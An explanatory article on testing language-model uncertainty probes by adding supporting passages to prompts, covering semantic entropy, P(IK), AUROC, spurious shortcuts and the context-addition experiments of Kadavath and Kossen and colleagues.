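# Testing uncertainty probes on language models by changing the input

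## What an uncertainty probe is and why a good test score is not enough

An uncertainty probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and estimates how likely the model is to be unsure of an answer, or to get it wrong. Language models write false answers as fluently as true ones, so it is hard to tell them apart from the text alone. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 mostly want probes to flag answers that are probably false and to decide when a system should stop and look something up. For the first use, *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared nineteen kinds of internal signal. For the second, *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of systems that search for documents, lists three methods (CtrlA, UAR and SeaKR) that use the model's internal states to decide when to search.

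Both jobs need an estimate that tracks which questions the model can answer. A probe that has only learned which kinds of question tend to be hard would trigger searches for facts the model already has, and would miss gaps in subjects where the model usually does well. "The model knows the answer" here means that the model reliably produces the right answer when asked.

### Hidden states and the linear probe

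A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a stack of layers, and after each layer every token position has a vector of numbers called a hidden state. Each hidden state depends only on the token at that position and the ones before it, so the hidden state at the last token of a prompt can carry information about the whole prompt. For the small model in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the last token of a question has 29 vectors of 2,048 numbers each, or nearly 60,000 numbers, before the model starts to answer.

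A probe usually takes just one of those vectors, from one layer and one position. Call it h. The standard linear probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, b is a constant added to that sum, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives p = 0.5, a total of 2 gives about 0.88, and a total of −2 gives about 0.12. Training chooses w and b so that p is high on examples labeled "wrong" or "uncertain" and low on the rest. It does not change the language model. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) have this form, with a separate probe for each layer studied.

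Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along it a given state lies. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found such a direction even more simply, by taking the difference between the average hidden state for questions a model went on to answer correctly and the average for those it got wrong. On trivia questions, this worked robustly with as few as 160 examples, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of 48,540. In all six models, scores were poor in the early layers, improved until about the middle layers, and then levelled off.

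The probe is kept linear because a more flexible classifier might work out the target for itself from the information in h, in which case its success would be due to the classifier. A linear probe can only pick up what already lies along some direction in h. It also takes very little compute. The hallucination detector in *Grounding Probes* (2026) computes a single dot product, which takes under half a millisecond once the hidden state is available. Keeping the probe linear seems to lose little performance, since Srey and colleagues found that more flexible probes gained little on hidden states when training and test questions came from the same dataset, and generally did worse when they came from different ones. However, a working probe does not show whether the model uses the direction it reads when producing an answer.

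### Where the labels come from

The formula is the same whatever the probe is meant to detect. The labels make it an uncertainty probe, and researchers create these labels in several ways.

Correctness labels are the most direct kind, and a probe that uses them is called a correctness probe. The researcher asks the model a question with a known answer, takes a single response, and marks it right or wrong. This is usually done at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. (At temperature 1, it draws each token at random according to its computed probabilities.) Marking can be difficult because a right answer can share few words with the reference answer. Srey and colleagues compared word-overlap scores with the verdicts of a second language model acting as judge, and found that the judge's labels produced the highest-scoring probes.

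If a model answers a question correctly only some of the time, a single answer is weak evidence of how often it is right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) therefore sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1. They trained a classifier to predict P(IK), short for "I know", which is the probability that the model will answer the question correctly. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the training set included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The prediction that best fits those 30 copies is two thirds, so the classifier can learn the proportion of correct answers from yes-or-no labels.

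Their classifier resembles a linear probe and, like many probes, reads the last token of the input. But Kadavath and colleagues retrained the entire language model along with it, so the hidden states could change to suit the task. The share of right answers is also an imperfect measure of what a model knows. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers in that range at random will be right about three times in four.

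### Semantic entropy

Correctness labels and P(IK) both need an answer key. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure that doesn't need one. They ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree in meaning.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when everything falls on one outcome and grows as the outcomes become more numerous and more even. Computed over exact wordings it would mislead, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as disagreement. So the method groups the answers first. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, and a second language model decides whether they do. In the discrete version of the measure, the probability of a group is simply its share of the samples. With p₁, p₂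 and so on for these shares,

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose a model answers the question of who designed a certain bridge ten times. Six answers name one engineer in various wordings, three name another, and one names a third. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and they contribute about 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23 to the entropy, for a total of 0.90 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differed, which is the maximum for ten samples.

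This calculation does not use the real designer's name, so a model that names the same wrong engineer ten times gets a semantic entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only answers that are wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations. Semantic entropy can also be too high. In one of their examples, some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The grouping step put these into different groups, so the model was scored as uncertain although the answers did not conflict.

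High semantic entropy can also have two different causes. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, draw the usual distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more information would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in whatever produces the data, and it remains however much one learns. For a language model, the closest thing to aleatoric uncertainty is a prompt with several acceptable continuations. In Evans's question about composite integers, for example, a model could know every correct answer and still give ten different ones. Farquhar and colleagues state that they do not separate the two kinds, so a probe trained on semantic entropy learns from a mixture. This matters when someone adds information to a prompt. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*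 (2026) says, in its discussion of document search, that retrieved evidence reduces the epistemic part by filling a gap in the model's knowledge, but can add new uncertainty if it is irrelevant or contradictory.

### Semantic entropy probes

The drawback of semantic entropy is that it requires five to ten answers to every question instead of one. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) therefore trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy from a hidden state. For each training question, they generated one answer in the ordinary way and stored a hidden state. They then drew ten more answers at temperature 1 and computed their discrete semantic entropy. After training, the probe needs only the hidden state for a new question.

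Semantic entropy is a numerical score, but Kossen and colleagues wanted a yes-or-no label, partly to make comparison with correctness probes easier. For each candidate threshold, they averaged the scores below it and the scores above it separately, then added up the squared distances between each score and the average on its own side. They picked the threshold with the smallest total. For six questions with entropies of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 1.6, 1.9 and 2.3, a threshold between 0.5 and 1.6 gives a total of about 0.37. A threshold between 1.6 and 1.9 gives about 1.54, so the lower threshold is better.

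Whether an entropy counts as "high" therefore depends on the questions and the model that supplied the scores. The bridge question, at 0.90, would fall on the low side in this small set, but it could fall on the high side in a dataset where most questions score close to zero. The probe outputs a probability that the entropy is above the cut, so a p of 0.9 does not mean an entropy of 0.9.

Kossen and colleagues read the hidden state at two positions, the last token of the question and the last token of the answer. (The literature calls these TBG, "token before generating", and SLT, "second last token", because an end marker follows the answer.) The state at the first position depends only on the prompt, while the state at the second can also reflect the reply. Probes that read after the answer separated high from low entropy with scores between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset,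 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Probes that read before the answer did slightly worse, but they let a system decline to answer, or run a search, before it generates anything. They are also easier to interpret, because they cannot be relying on the wording or length of the reply.

### What the scores measure

The score in those results is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the probe gives a higher estimate of error to a randomly chosen question the model got wrong than to a randomly chosen question it got right. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 and 0.6 to two questions that the model got wrong, and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three that it got right. Of the six pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the probe orders five correctly, failing only on 0.6 against 0.7. Its AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

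The AUROC depends only on the order of the five numbers, so halving them all leaves it at 0.83, even though they now stand for different chances of error. A probe is calibrated if its probabilities can be taken at face value. For example, among the questions to which it gives a 30% chance of error, the model should get about 30% wrong. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which sorts the predictions into bins, usually ten, and averages the gap between the predicted and observed error rates, so zero is perfect.

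A classifier can have a high AUROC and still be poorly calibrated. The largest P(IK) classifier that Kadavath and colleagues trained only on trivia questions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and was very well calibrated on them. Its AUROC on arithmetic problems was even higher, at 0.928, but on tasks outside its training its probabilities were often far off, and mostly too low.

### The trouble with held-out questions

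Researchers normally test a probe on held-out questions, which they set aside from the dataset before training. This shows whether the probe has merely memorised its training examples, but not whether it relies on patterns that run through the whole dataset, because the held-out questions share those patterns.

An invented example shows that a probe can score well using only such a regularity. In a dataset of 1,000 questions, half ask for the capital of a country and half for the birth year of a minor historical figure. The model gets 90% of the capitals right and 20% of the birth years. A probe detects only which kind of question it is given, and outputs a 10% chance of error for every capital and an 80% chance for every birth year. Its AUROC is about 0.85, counting ties as half. It is also perfectly calibrated, because the model gets 10% of the capitals and 80% of the birth years wrong.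 Any number of new questions in the same proportions would give the same result.

Yet this probe cannot separate the hundred birth-year questions that the model answers correctly from the four hundred that it gets wrong. Its AUROC is exactly 0.5 within each kind of question. The probe might still be useful for flagging likely errors if the questions always come in this same mix. But the 0.85 does not show that the hidden states carry a signal of what the model has learned about a particular person, or that the probe's estimate would change if the model learned the date.

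In this example, the kind of question is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but is not what the probe is meant to detect. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) calls such features "question-side shortcuts". Kadavath and colleagues had raised the same worry in a footnote, conceding that their classifier might be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether this model can answer it. Semantic entropy labels do not remove the problem, because the model's answers vary more in meaning for some kinds of question than for others.

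A partial remedy is to compare the probe with a predictor that doesn't use the model's hidden states. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a score of 0.881 for a probe that predicts whether a model's program will pass its tests, against 0.657 for prompt length alone, so length explains some of the signal but clearly not all of it. For trivia questions, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a classifier on the question text, with no access to the activations of the model under test, and it beat the probe on held-out questions for five of their six models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the text classifier scored 0.852 and the probe 0.804. A classifier can therefore reach 0.80 on that dataset without access to that model's hidden states, although this doesn't show that the probe was reading the same features as the text classifier.

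When both moved to other factual datasets, the probe did better in nearly every case, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as evidence that the activations hold information the text does not. That is a reasonable inference, and transfer to new datasets is a harder test than held-out questions. Srey and colleagues found that scores dropped clearly under transfer across seven datasets, and concluded that results within one dataset are not enough to judge a probe. But transfer scores are also ambiguous. A probe may fail on a new dataset because it relied on quirks of the old one, or because a different format shifts the hidden states in ways unrelated to knowledge. It may also succeed because both datasets share the same spurious feature. Obscure names could plausibly be such a feature, since they probably go with wrong answers in almost any collection of trivia. As long as the questions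 a model can answer differ in other respects from those it can't, a good score could mean that the probe detects whether the model knows the answer, or only that it detects those other differences. Distinguishing the two requires testing the same question in two conditions, one in which the model can answer it and one in which it cannot.

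## The reasoning behind a test that changes the input

Asking a model the same question in two conditions requires changing the prompt, and almost any such change alters several things at once. A causal diagram helps keep track of them.

### Two routes to the same estimate

A prompt has surface features, such as its length, its format and the kind of question it asks. Together with the model's weights, it also determines whether the model can produce the right answer. Both leave traces in the hidden state, which is all the probe has to go on. The prompt can therefore affect the probe's estimate in two ways:

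prompt → surface features → hidden state → estimate

prompt → ability to answer → hidden state → estimate

"Ability to answer" here stands for whatever the model has computed that makes the right answer likely to follow.

The training labels record ability, but the probe can learn to rely on surface features instead when they correlate with ability, as they did for the capitals and birth years. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrates an extreme case, in which the representation lacked the feature being probed for. When nothing else in the data correlated with that feature, the probe's accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. Its accuracy rose as the missing feature became more strongly correlated with a feature the representation did contain.

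For this reason, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then check with causal interventions or other methods. In the diagram above, a good intervention changes either ability or the surface features, but not both. If only ability changes and the estimate changes with it, surface features cannot explain the change in the estimate.

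*Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) used this kind of test on probes that detect a noun's grammatical gender or number. Probes trained only on ordinary text were nearly perfect on such text, but comparing them with probes also trained on altered sentences showed that they were sensitive to spurious correlations. Swapping a singular noun for a plural one changes fairly little else, whereas it is much harder to change whether a model can answer a question without changing anything else.

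### What a passage changes besides ability

Context addition is an attempt at this. For example, a researcher puts a short biography that includes the birth date in front of a question about the birth year of a minor historical figure. The question's wording, topic and source dataset stay the same, as does the obscurity of the name. A probe that detected only birth-year questions would give the same estimate with or without the biography, so the test does detect reliance on the spurious feature in the earlier example.

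However, the prompt is now longer. It contains a passage, perhaps with a label such as "Document:", that shares words with the question, and the name appears twice instead of once. Sometimes the instructions change too. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) studies retrieval-augmented generation, which means giving a model documents from a search. When there was no document, the prompt just told the model to answer the question. When there was one, the prompt told it to answer in at most ten tokens, using either the document or its memory. A length limit could make sampled answers more alike even if the document were useless.

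These changes can have large effects on the hidden state and on whether the model answers at all. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, compared the state at the last token of the prompt with and without a document in three large models. Random documents often moved it further than relevant ones did. In the models' instruction-tuned versions, large shifts went with refusals to answer. For example, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B correctly answered every question in a trivia set without a document. When a random document came first, it got only 1.7% right and declined to answer 97.6%. The base version, tested in the same way on the questions it had answered correctly without a document, still got 89.4% right.

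A passage with the answer in it may also fail to help. *KScope* (2025) tested nine models on four datasets and found that supporting context made consistently correct answers more common throughout, but by much less on some datasets than on others. In some cases the context seemed to confuse the models into guessing. *A Context-Aware Dual-Metric Framework for Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that was given a passage saying Normandy had been exporting "fighting horsemen". When asked for one of the Normans' major exports, the model gave a mixture of answers including armor, horses and knights. If a model's uncertainty stays the same after a passage is added, the model may have already known the answer or may have failed to use the passage. The researcher therefore has to measure the reference uncertainty with and without the passage, and cannot assume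 that the passage lowered it.

### What the probe is supposed to track

There are at least four things that an uncertainty probe might be reading, and they lead to different predictions about its estimate of uncertainty.

| What the probe reads | Supporting context, model could not answer before | Supporting context, model could already answer | Control context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to answer this prompt | Falls | Stays low | Little change, if ability is unchanged |
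| Parametric knowledge | Stays high | Stays low | No change |
| Question difficulty | No change | No change | No change |
| Prompt format | Rises or falls | Moves the same way | Moves the same way |

Parametric knowledge is what the model can answer from its weights alone. When the prompt is only a question, having this knowledge is the same as being able to answer the prompt. Every label in an ordinary training set therefore fits both descriptions, so training doesn't determine which one the probe will track when the prompt also includes a passage.

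Adding a biography to the prompt does not change the model's weights, so a probe of parametric knowledge should give the same uncertainty estimate as before. A probe of the model's ability to answer this prompt should give a lower one. The same result would count as a pass for one probe and a failure for the other, so researchers need to state what the probe is meant to measure before they run the test.

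The right target for a probe depends on its use. If the probe helps decide whether to search for a document, it should predict whether the model can answer without one. If a document has already been found and the decision is whether to show the user the answer, the probe should predict whether the model can answer with that document. There is some reason to think hidden states could support either kind of probe. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which knowledge from the weights and knowledge from the prompt coexisted and passed through largely separate attention circuits (attention is the mechanism that moves information between token positions).

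The table also shows a limit of the method. The estimate should stay the same whether the probe tracks parametric knowledge or question difficulty, so an unchanged estimate doesn't show which one it tracks. Separating the two requires changing what the model has learned while keeping the question the same.

Researchers also must decide whether the probe should track uncertainty or error. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones, and it separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. The models often gave wrong answers consistently. Researchers could create the same situation deliberately by adding a passage that states a false answer. If the model accepts the passage, its answers will be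 consistent but wrong, so the score from a semantic entropy probe should fall and the score from a probe for error should rise.

### Why a drop is weak evidence

Suppose a probe's stated target is the model's ability to answer the prompt it is given, and the probe's uncertainty estimate falls when the researcher adds supporting context. A probe that tracks this ability should respond this way, but a probe that tracks the prompt's format might too.

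With a linear probe it is easy to see why. The passage changes the hidden state from h to h′, so the total that goes into the sigmoid changes by w·(h′ − h). For a format-reading probe, the sign of this number depends on which surface features the probe happened to pick up. Without knowing them, one might as well toss a coin. Say, then, that a format-reading probe drops half the time, and that a tracking probe drops 95% of the time. (These figures are invented.) The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two probabilities:

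likelihood ratio = 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9

Someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely should now favor tracking by 1.9 to 1, a probability of about 66%. That is a small increase from 50%, even though the result came out exactly as hoped.

Testing more questions helps less than one might expect. If the researcher adds passages to a thousand questions using the same template, the template probably shifts the hidden state in a similar direction each time. A format-reading probe that drops on one question will then tend to drop on most of the others. A significance test would show that the drop is not due to chance, but both explanations already agree on that. (The drop does count against parametric knowledge and question difficulty, which predict no change.)

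A control context makes the evidence stronger. In the birth-year example, the control could be a biography of the same person, matched in style and length, with the date left out. The researcher checks whether the probe's estimate is clearly lower with the supporting passage than with the control. Suppose a tracking probe shows this gap 90% of the time. A format-reading probe should respond to the two passages almost identically, so suppose it shows the gap only 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.90/0.05 = 18, which raises the probability of tracking from 50% to about 95%.

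The 5% matters most here, and it depends on how well the passages match. If the control passage is about something else entirely, it differs from the supporting passage in vocabulary, overlap with the question and whether it mentions the person. A format-reading probe might then show a gap 30% of the time, and the likelihood ratio would be only 3. The refusals that Yeh and Li observed are another problem, because the control could create a gap by raising the estimate while the supporting passage does nothing. The condition with no passage still helps rule this out. When Kossen and colleagues used context addition to check their semantic entropy probes for spurious correlations, they compared prompts with and without a supporting passage and had no control passage.

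### Uncertainty as distance from a better-prompted model

So far "the ability to answer this prompt" has been an informal idea. Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, offer a formal definition of epistemic uncertainty that also depends on the prompt. They imagine an ideal predictor that lacks no relevant knowledge. If P\*(y) is the probability it gives to each possible next token y, and P(y) is the probability that the actual model gives, then

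total uncertainty = −Σ P\*(y) ln P(y) = H(P\*) + KL(P\* ‖ P)

H(P\*), the entropy of the ideal predictions, is the aleatoric part because it remains even when no knowledge is missing. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the epistemic part. It is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ more. If only one token is right and the model gives it a probability of 0.25, the total is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39 nats, all of it epistemic. If two tokens are equally acceptable and the model gives each 0.5, the total is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, all of it aleatoric.

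Nobody has access to P\*, so Bakman and colleagues replace the ideal predictor with the same model after perfect prompting. That means putting in front of the input whatever text brings the model's predictions closest to the ideal, on average over all inputs. The weights are the same with and without this text, so the difference has to lie in the activations. They prove that

epistemic uncertainty ≤ 2‖W‖ · ‖h\* − h‖

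where h is the model's hidden state at the last layer, h\* is the corresponding state of the perfectly prompted model, and W is the matrix that turns hidden states into scores for each token. The bars denote the size of a vector or matrix. Finally, they break h\* − h down into differences along meaningful directions, which they call feature gaps.

For questions that come with a passage, Bakman and colleagues suggest that three features account for most of the distance: whether the model relies on the passage, whether it understands the passage, and whether it is honest. To find the direction for understanding, they compare the hidden states for a passage with those for the same passage with the correct answer added at the end. This is similar to context addition, but they use it to build a probe rather than to test one. They then combine the three features using weights fitted to correctness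 labels, with 256 labelled examples in all. On HotpotQA, where answering requires several facts, the combined probe had an AUROC of 0.78 for Llama 3.1 8B, against 0.73 for an ordinary classifier trained on hidden states. For Mistral 7B on questions about long stories, it did worse than the classifier, at 0.65 against 0.71.

This definition supports the idea that a probe of epistemic uncertainty should respond when the prompt improves. It does not justify using the size of the change in the hidden state to measure uncertainty, because the inequality gives only an upper limit, and two hidden states can be far apart and still lead to similar predictions. Perfect prompting also differs from supplying the answer. The ideal text is the one that works best on average, so it need not contain any particular person's birth year. If the weights don't contain that year either, the gap could be small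 even though the model can't reliably give the year with or without the ideal text. This matters less in the setting Bakman and colleagues study, where the passage is supposed to contain the information needed to answer.

*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives a formula closer to what a context test measures. It takes the entropy of the model's answers to the question alone and subtracts their average entropy over the contexts that might accompany the question. If the entropy is 1.5 nats without a passage and averages 0.4 with one, context removes 1.1 nats on average. A tracking probe's output should fall most on questions where this difference is large and barely change where it is close to zero. There is no particular reason to expect a shift caused by format to follow that pattern.

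### How uncertainty should respond to a document

Soudani and colleagues propose axioms for how any good measure of uncertainty should behave when a document is added to the prompt. They assume the document is true and contains no contradictory information about the question. Their "positively consistent" axiom, for example, applies when a model gives answer r₁ to question q alone and r₂ when the prompt also includes document c. If r₁ and r₂ mean the same and c supports them, the uncertainty of r₂ must be lower than that of r₁.

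The table below lists all five axioms. It also gives Llama 2 7B's average semantic entropy on PopQA, a dataset that includes many little-known subjects, before and after adding a document to the input. The search model Contriever supplied the documents, except in the last row, where they were random.

| Axiom | What happens | Uncertainty should | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positively consistent | Answer stays the same and the document supports it | Fall | 3.79 → 3.16 |
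| Negatively consistent | Answer stays the same and the document contradicts it | Rise | 4.10 → 3.38 |
| Positively changed | Model switches from a contradicted answer to a supported one | Fall | 5.09 → 3.01 |
| Negatively changed | Model switches from a supported answer to a contradicted one | Rise | 4.19 → 3.41 |
| Neutrally consistent | Answer stays the same and the document is unrelated | Stay about the same | 3.90 → 4.32 |

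(These values can exceed 2.30, the maximum for ten samples under the discrete measure, because this version of semantic entropy uses token probabilities.)

The two axioms about changed answers follow from the premise that a wrong answer should always come with more uncertainty than a right one. This premise is reasonable for a correctness probe but less so for semantic entropy, since Farquhar and colleagues never claimed that semantic entropy would catch errors a model makes consistently. Soudani and colleagues regard the other three axioms as intuitive and do not derive them.

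The tests covered seven methods, two 7B models and three datasets. Four methods use token probabilities (predictive entropy, semantic entropy, and a variant of each that gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning). The other three measure how similar the sampled answers are. With Llama 2 on PopQA, average uncertainty fell under all seven methods in each of the first four situations, including the two where it should have risen. The other datasets and Mistral 7B mostly showed the same pattern. One exception was predictive entropy, which rose as it should on trivia questions when the model switched to a wrong answer. Results for unrelated documents were mixed, and all seven methods passed only with Mistral on PopQA.

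If a researcher had tested only passages that supported the model's final answer, all seven methods would have passed on PopQA with Llama 2. Averaged over all PopQA questions, Mistral's semantic entropy was 5.66 with no document, 3.73 with a random one and 3.26 with one chosen to contain the answer. The random document produced about four fifths of the full drop, which suggests that the mere presence of a document can lower entropy, although the change in instructions may account for some of the effect. For Llama 2, the share was under a third. On trivia questions, random documents barely changed semantic entropy in either model.

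A weakness of the main analysis is that it did not check what the documents said. Soudani and colleagues counted an answer as supported if it matched the answer key and as contradicted if it didn't, so in some cases the document itself may have been misleading. They repeated the analysis with a classifier that compared each document with the answer, and the methods still failed the same two axioms. They also found that multiplying semantic entropy by a factor based on how well the document supports the answer raised its AUROC on PopQA from 0.64 to 0.72. This suggests that the original scores did not sufficiently reflect that support. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Binz, Soudani and Hasibi, 2026) uses the effect of removing context as an uncertainty signal. The method takes the answer a model gave with a document and an image, recalculates the probability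 of that answer without one or both of them, and passes all the probabilities to a trained scorer.

The axioms are also limited because they assume that a prompt contains no contradictions. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) gave models pairs of biomedical documents that disagreed. Adding an incorrect document to a correct one reliably made the models less certain. But when the prompt had only an incorrect document, adding a correct one before it made four of the models more certain, even though the evidence now conflicted. The models' uncertainty often seemed to depend on which document they followed, so the readings of a probe that accurately tracked this uncertainty would depend on that too.

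None of the seven methods that Soudani and colleagues tested reads hidden states, so their results do not show how a probe would respond. But if semantic entropy breaks an axiom by falling when a model sticks to an answer that the document contradicts, a probe that predicts semantic entropy perfectly will break it too. A correctness probe has a different target and could in principle satisfy the first four axioms.

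## Experiments that put the answer in the prompt

Two experiments established context addition as a test of uncertainty estimates. Kadavath and colleagues ran the first in 2022 on a model with 52 billion parameters. Kossen and colleagues ran the second in 2024 on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. Both models are old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

### An article before a trivia question

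Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions that comes with relevant Wikipedia articles. They left the articles out of the training inputs, but began each input with ten other trivia questions and their answers to show the model what format to use. So the text before the question during training wasn't about that question.

Their main example is "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" P(IK) for this question alone was 18%. When they put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%. The article's first sentence names the state and gives the date, so the answer is easy to find.

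They then compared P(IK) with and without an article across TriviaQA. They introduced the article as background information, cut it to 7,000 tokens if it was longer, and put the question after it. P(IK) was higher on average with the article, and shorter articles raised it more. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that the answer is easier to extract from a short article. This is plausible, but cutting the longest articles may also have removed the answer from some of them, or the classifier may react to length itself. The model's accuracy at each article length would help to decide between these explanations, but they report only P(IK) for this comparison.

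Even so, the rise in P(IK) shows that the classifier was not responding only to question difficulty, a possibility acknowledged in a footnote to the paper. Despite its name, P(IK) depends on what is in the prompt as well as on what the model knows from training.

### Hints for maths problems

For a second test, Kadavath and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. In one problem, four children collect points towards a class trip, and the model has to work out how many more points the class needs. The full hint is a worked solution that calculates each child's points, adds them up to 255 and subtracts this from the 400 required to get the answer, 145. The researchers made weaker hints by cutting the solution off partway through.

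The experiment used two classifiers, neither trained on GSM8K. One had trained only on TriviaQA, and the other on TriviaQA, story completion, arithmetic and short programs. P(IK) generally rose as the hint revealed more of the solution, more consistently for the second classifier. Longer hints also make the prompt longer, so length could again be a confounder. But longer hints raised P(IK) more than shorter ones, while longer articles had raised it less. A simple reaction to length can't easily explain both results, although articles and worked solutions are very different kinds of text.

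They also gave the second classifier wrong hints, which were attempts by the 52-billion-parameter model that ended in a wrong answer, and irrelevant hints, which came from other problems. Wrong hints raised P(IK) less than good ones did, and irrelevant hints lowered it.

Irrelevant hints have the same introduction as good ones, so if the classifier reacted only to the presence of a hint, P(IK) should have moved the same way for both. But irrelevant hints also contain different names and numbers from the problem, and a classifier that checked only for overlap in names and numbers would produce the observed pattern. The wrong hints are a better comparison because they are about the right problem, so overlap alone does not explain why P(IK) was lower with them than with good hints. Style might explain some of the gap, since the model wrote the wrong hints and the good hint in the published example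 looks like a prepared solution.

The right P(IK) after a wrong hint depends on how the model uses the hint. If the model follows it to the wrong answer, P(IK) should fall below its level without a hint. But a wrong solution can contain several correct steps, so it might still help. Kadavath and colleagues say that the models were partially fooled, though it is hard to tell how badly because they give no solve rates for the different kinds of hint.

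The evidence is how P(IK) changed from one hint to another. Its absolute level on these problems is not very informative, because without hints the second classifier had an AUROC of 0.752 on GSM8K and tended to be overconfident.

The experiment retrained the whole model along with the classifier, so it did not test a probe on a frozen model. The retraining could have strengthened a faint signal in the hidden states, or created one that the original model didn't have. But it gave the model no practice in judging whether an article contains an answer, so the estimate's response to articles must draw on abilities from before the retraining. The experiment shows that a large model can learn from bare questions to produce an estimate that also responds to articles and hints. It left open whether a linear probe could get such an estimate from unaltered hidden states.

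### The same idea with a probe on a frozen model

Kossen and colleagues took up this question with a semantic entropy probe, in what they called a "counterfactual context addition experiment".

Kossen and colleagues had a concrete reason to worry about spurious correlations. Their probes for Llama 2 7B scored very well even in early layers on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. They thought this was probably because many BioASQ questions ask for a yes or no, which leaves little room for answers to differ in meaning. BioASQ was the only one of their four datasets with many such questions, but they ran the context test on TriviaQA.

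Llama 2 7B answered TriviaQA questions as briefly as possible, with and without a passage that made the right answer easy to predict. The probe's training data included no prompts with such a passage.

| | Question alone | Passage added |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 26% | 78% |
| Semantic entropy | 1.84 | 0.50 |
| Probe's probability of high entropy | Concentrated around 0.9 | Clearly lower |

With ten sampled answers, an entropy of about 1.83 corresponds to one answer appearing three times, another twice and five others once each. An entropy of 0.50 corresponds to one answer appearing eight times and another twice. On the average question, then, the model's answers varied widely without the passage and mostly agreed with each other once it was added.

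Kossen and colleagues conclude that the probe accurately captures the model's behavior in this experiment. This conclusion has considerable support. They measured the reference uncertainty in both conditions, which showed that the passage made the model more consistent. They had also fixed the probe's weights before testing it on the new format. A large change in the prompt could have raised or lowered the probe's output, or made it meaningless, but the output fell along with the measured entropy.

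They also trained probes on all but one of their datasets and used them to predict wrong answers on the one left out. Semantic entropy probes beat correctness probes on all three models, by an average AUROC margin (on a 100-point scale) of 7.7 points for Llama 2 7B, 10.5 for Mistral 7B and 9.9 for Phi-3 Mini. One explanation they offer is that correctness probes learn features of the training data, such as a subject in which the model does well, while semantic entropy is closer to something the model itself represents. These results agree with the context test, but they are evidence from transfer, which has the ambiguities described earlier.

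### How much the second result supports

The test rules out a probe that uses only the question. But a probe could rank questions without a passage entirely by their type and still react when a passage is added, because the passage moves the hidden state along the probe's direction. We therefore can't tell from the drop how much of the probe's AUROC on ordinary questions comes from spurious features.

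Comparing whole distributions can also hide a probe's errors on individual questions. Suppose that passages resolve seven questions out of ten and leave the model as uncertain as before on the other three. A good probe's output falls from 0.9 to 0.2 on the seven and stays at 0.9 on the three. A probe that responds only to the passages' length might instead fall from 0.9 to 0.2 on the seven questions with the shortest passages and stay at 0.9 on the three with the longest. The two probes produce identical distributions, with and without passages, although the second may be wrong about several of the questions. Telling them apart requires matching each question's change in entropy with its change in the probe's output, but Kossen and colleagues report only the overall shift.

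Their data should have allowed that comparison. Since accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, between 52% and 74% of the questions must have gone from wrong to right. The other 26% to 48% were already right, stayed wrong or went from right to wrong. On many of these, the entropy probably changed much less. If the probe's estimate fell as far on these questions as on those that went from wrong to right, that would suggest it was responding to the format.

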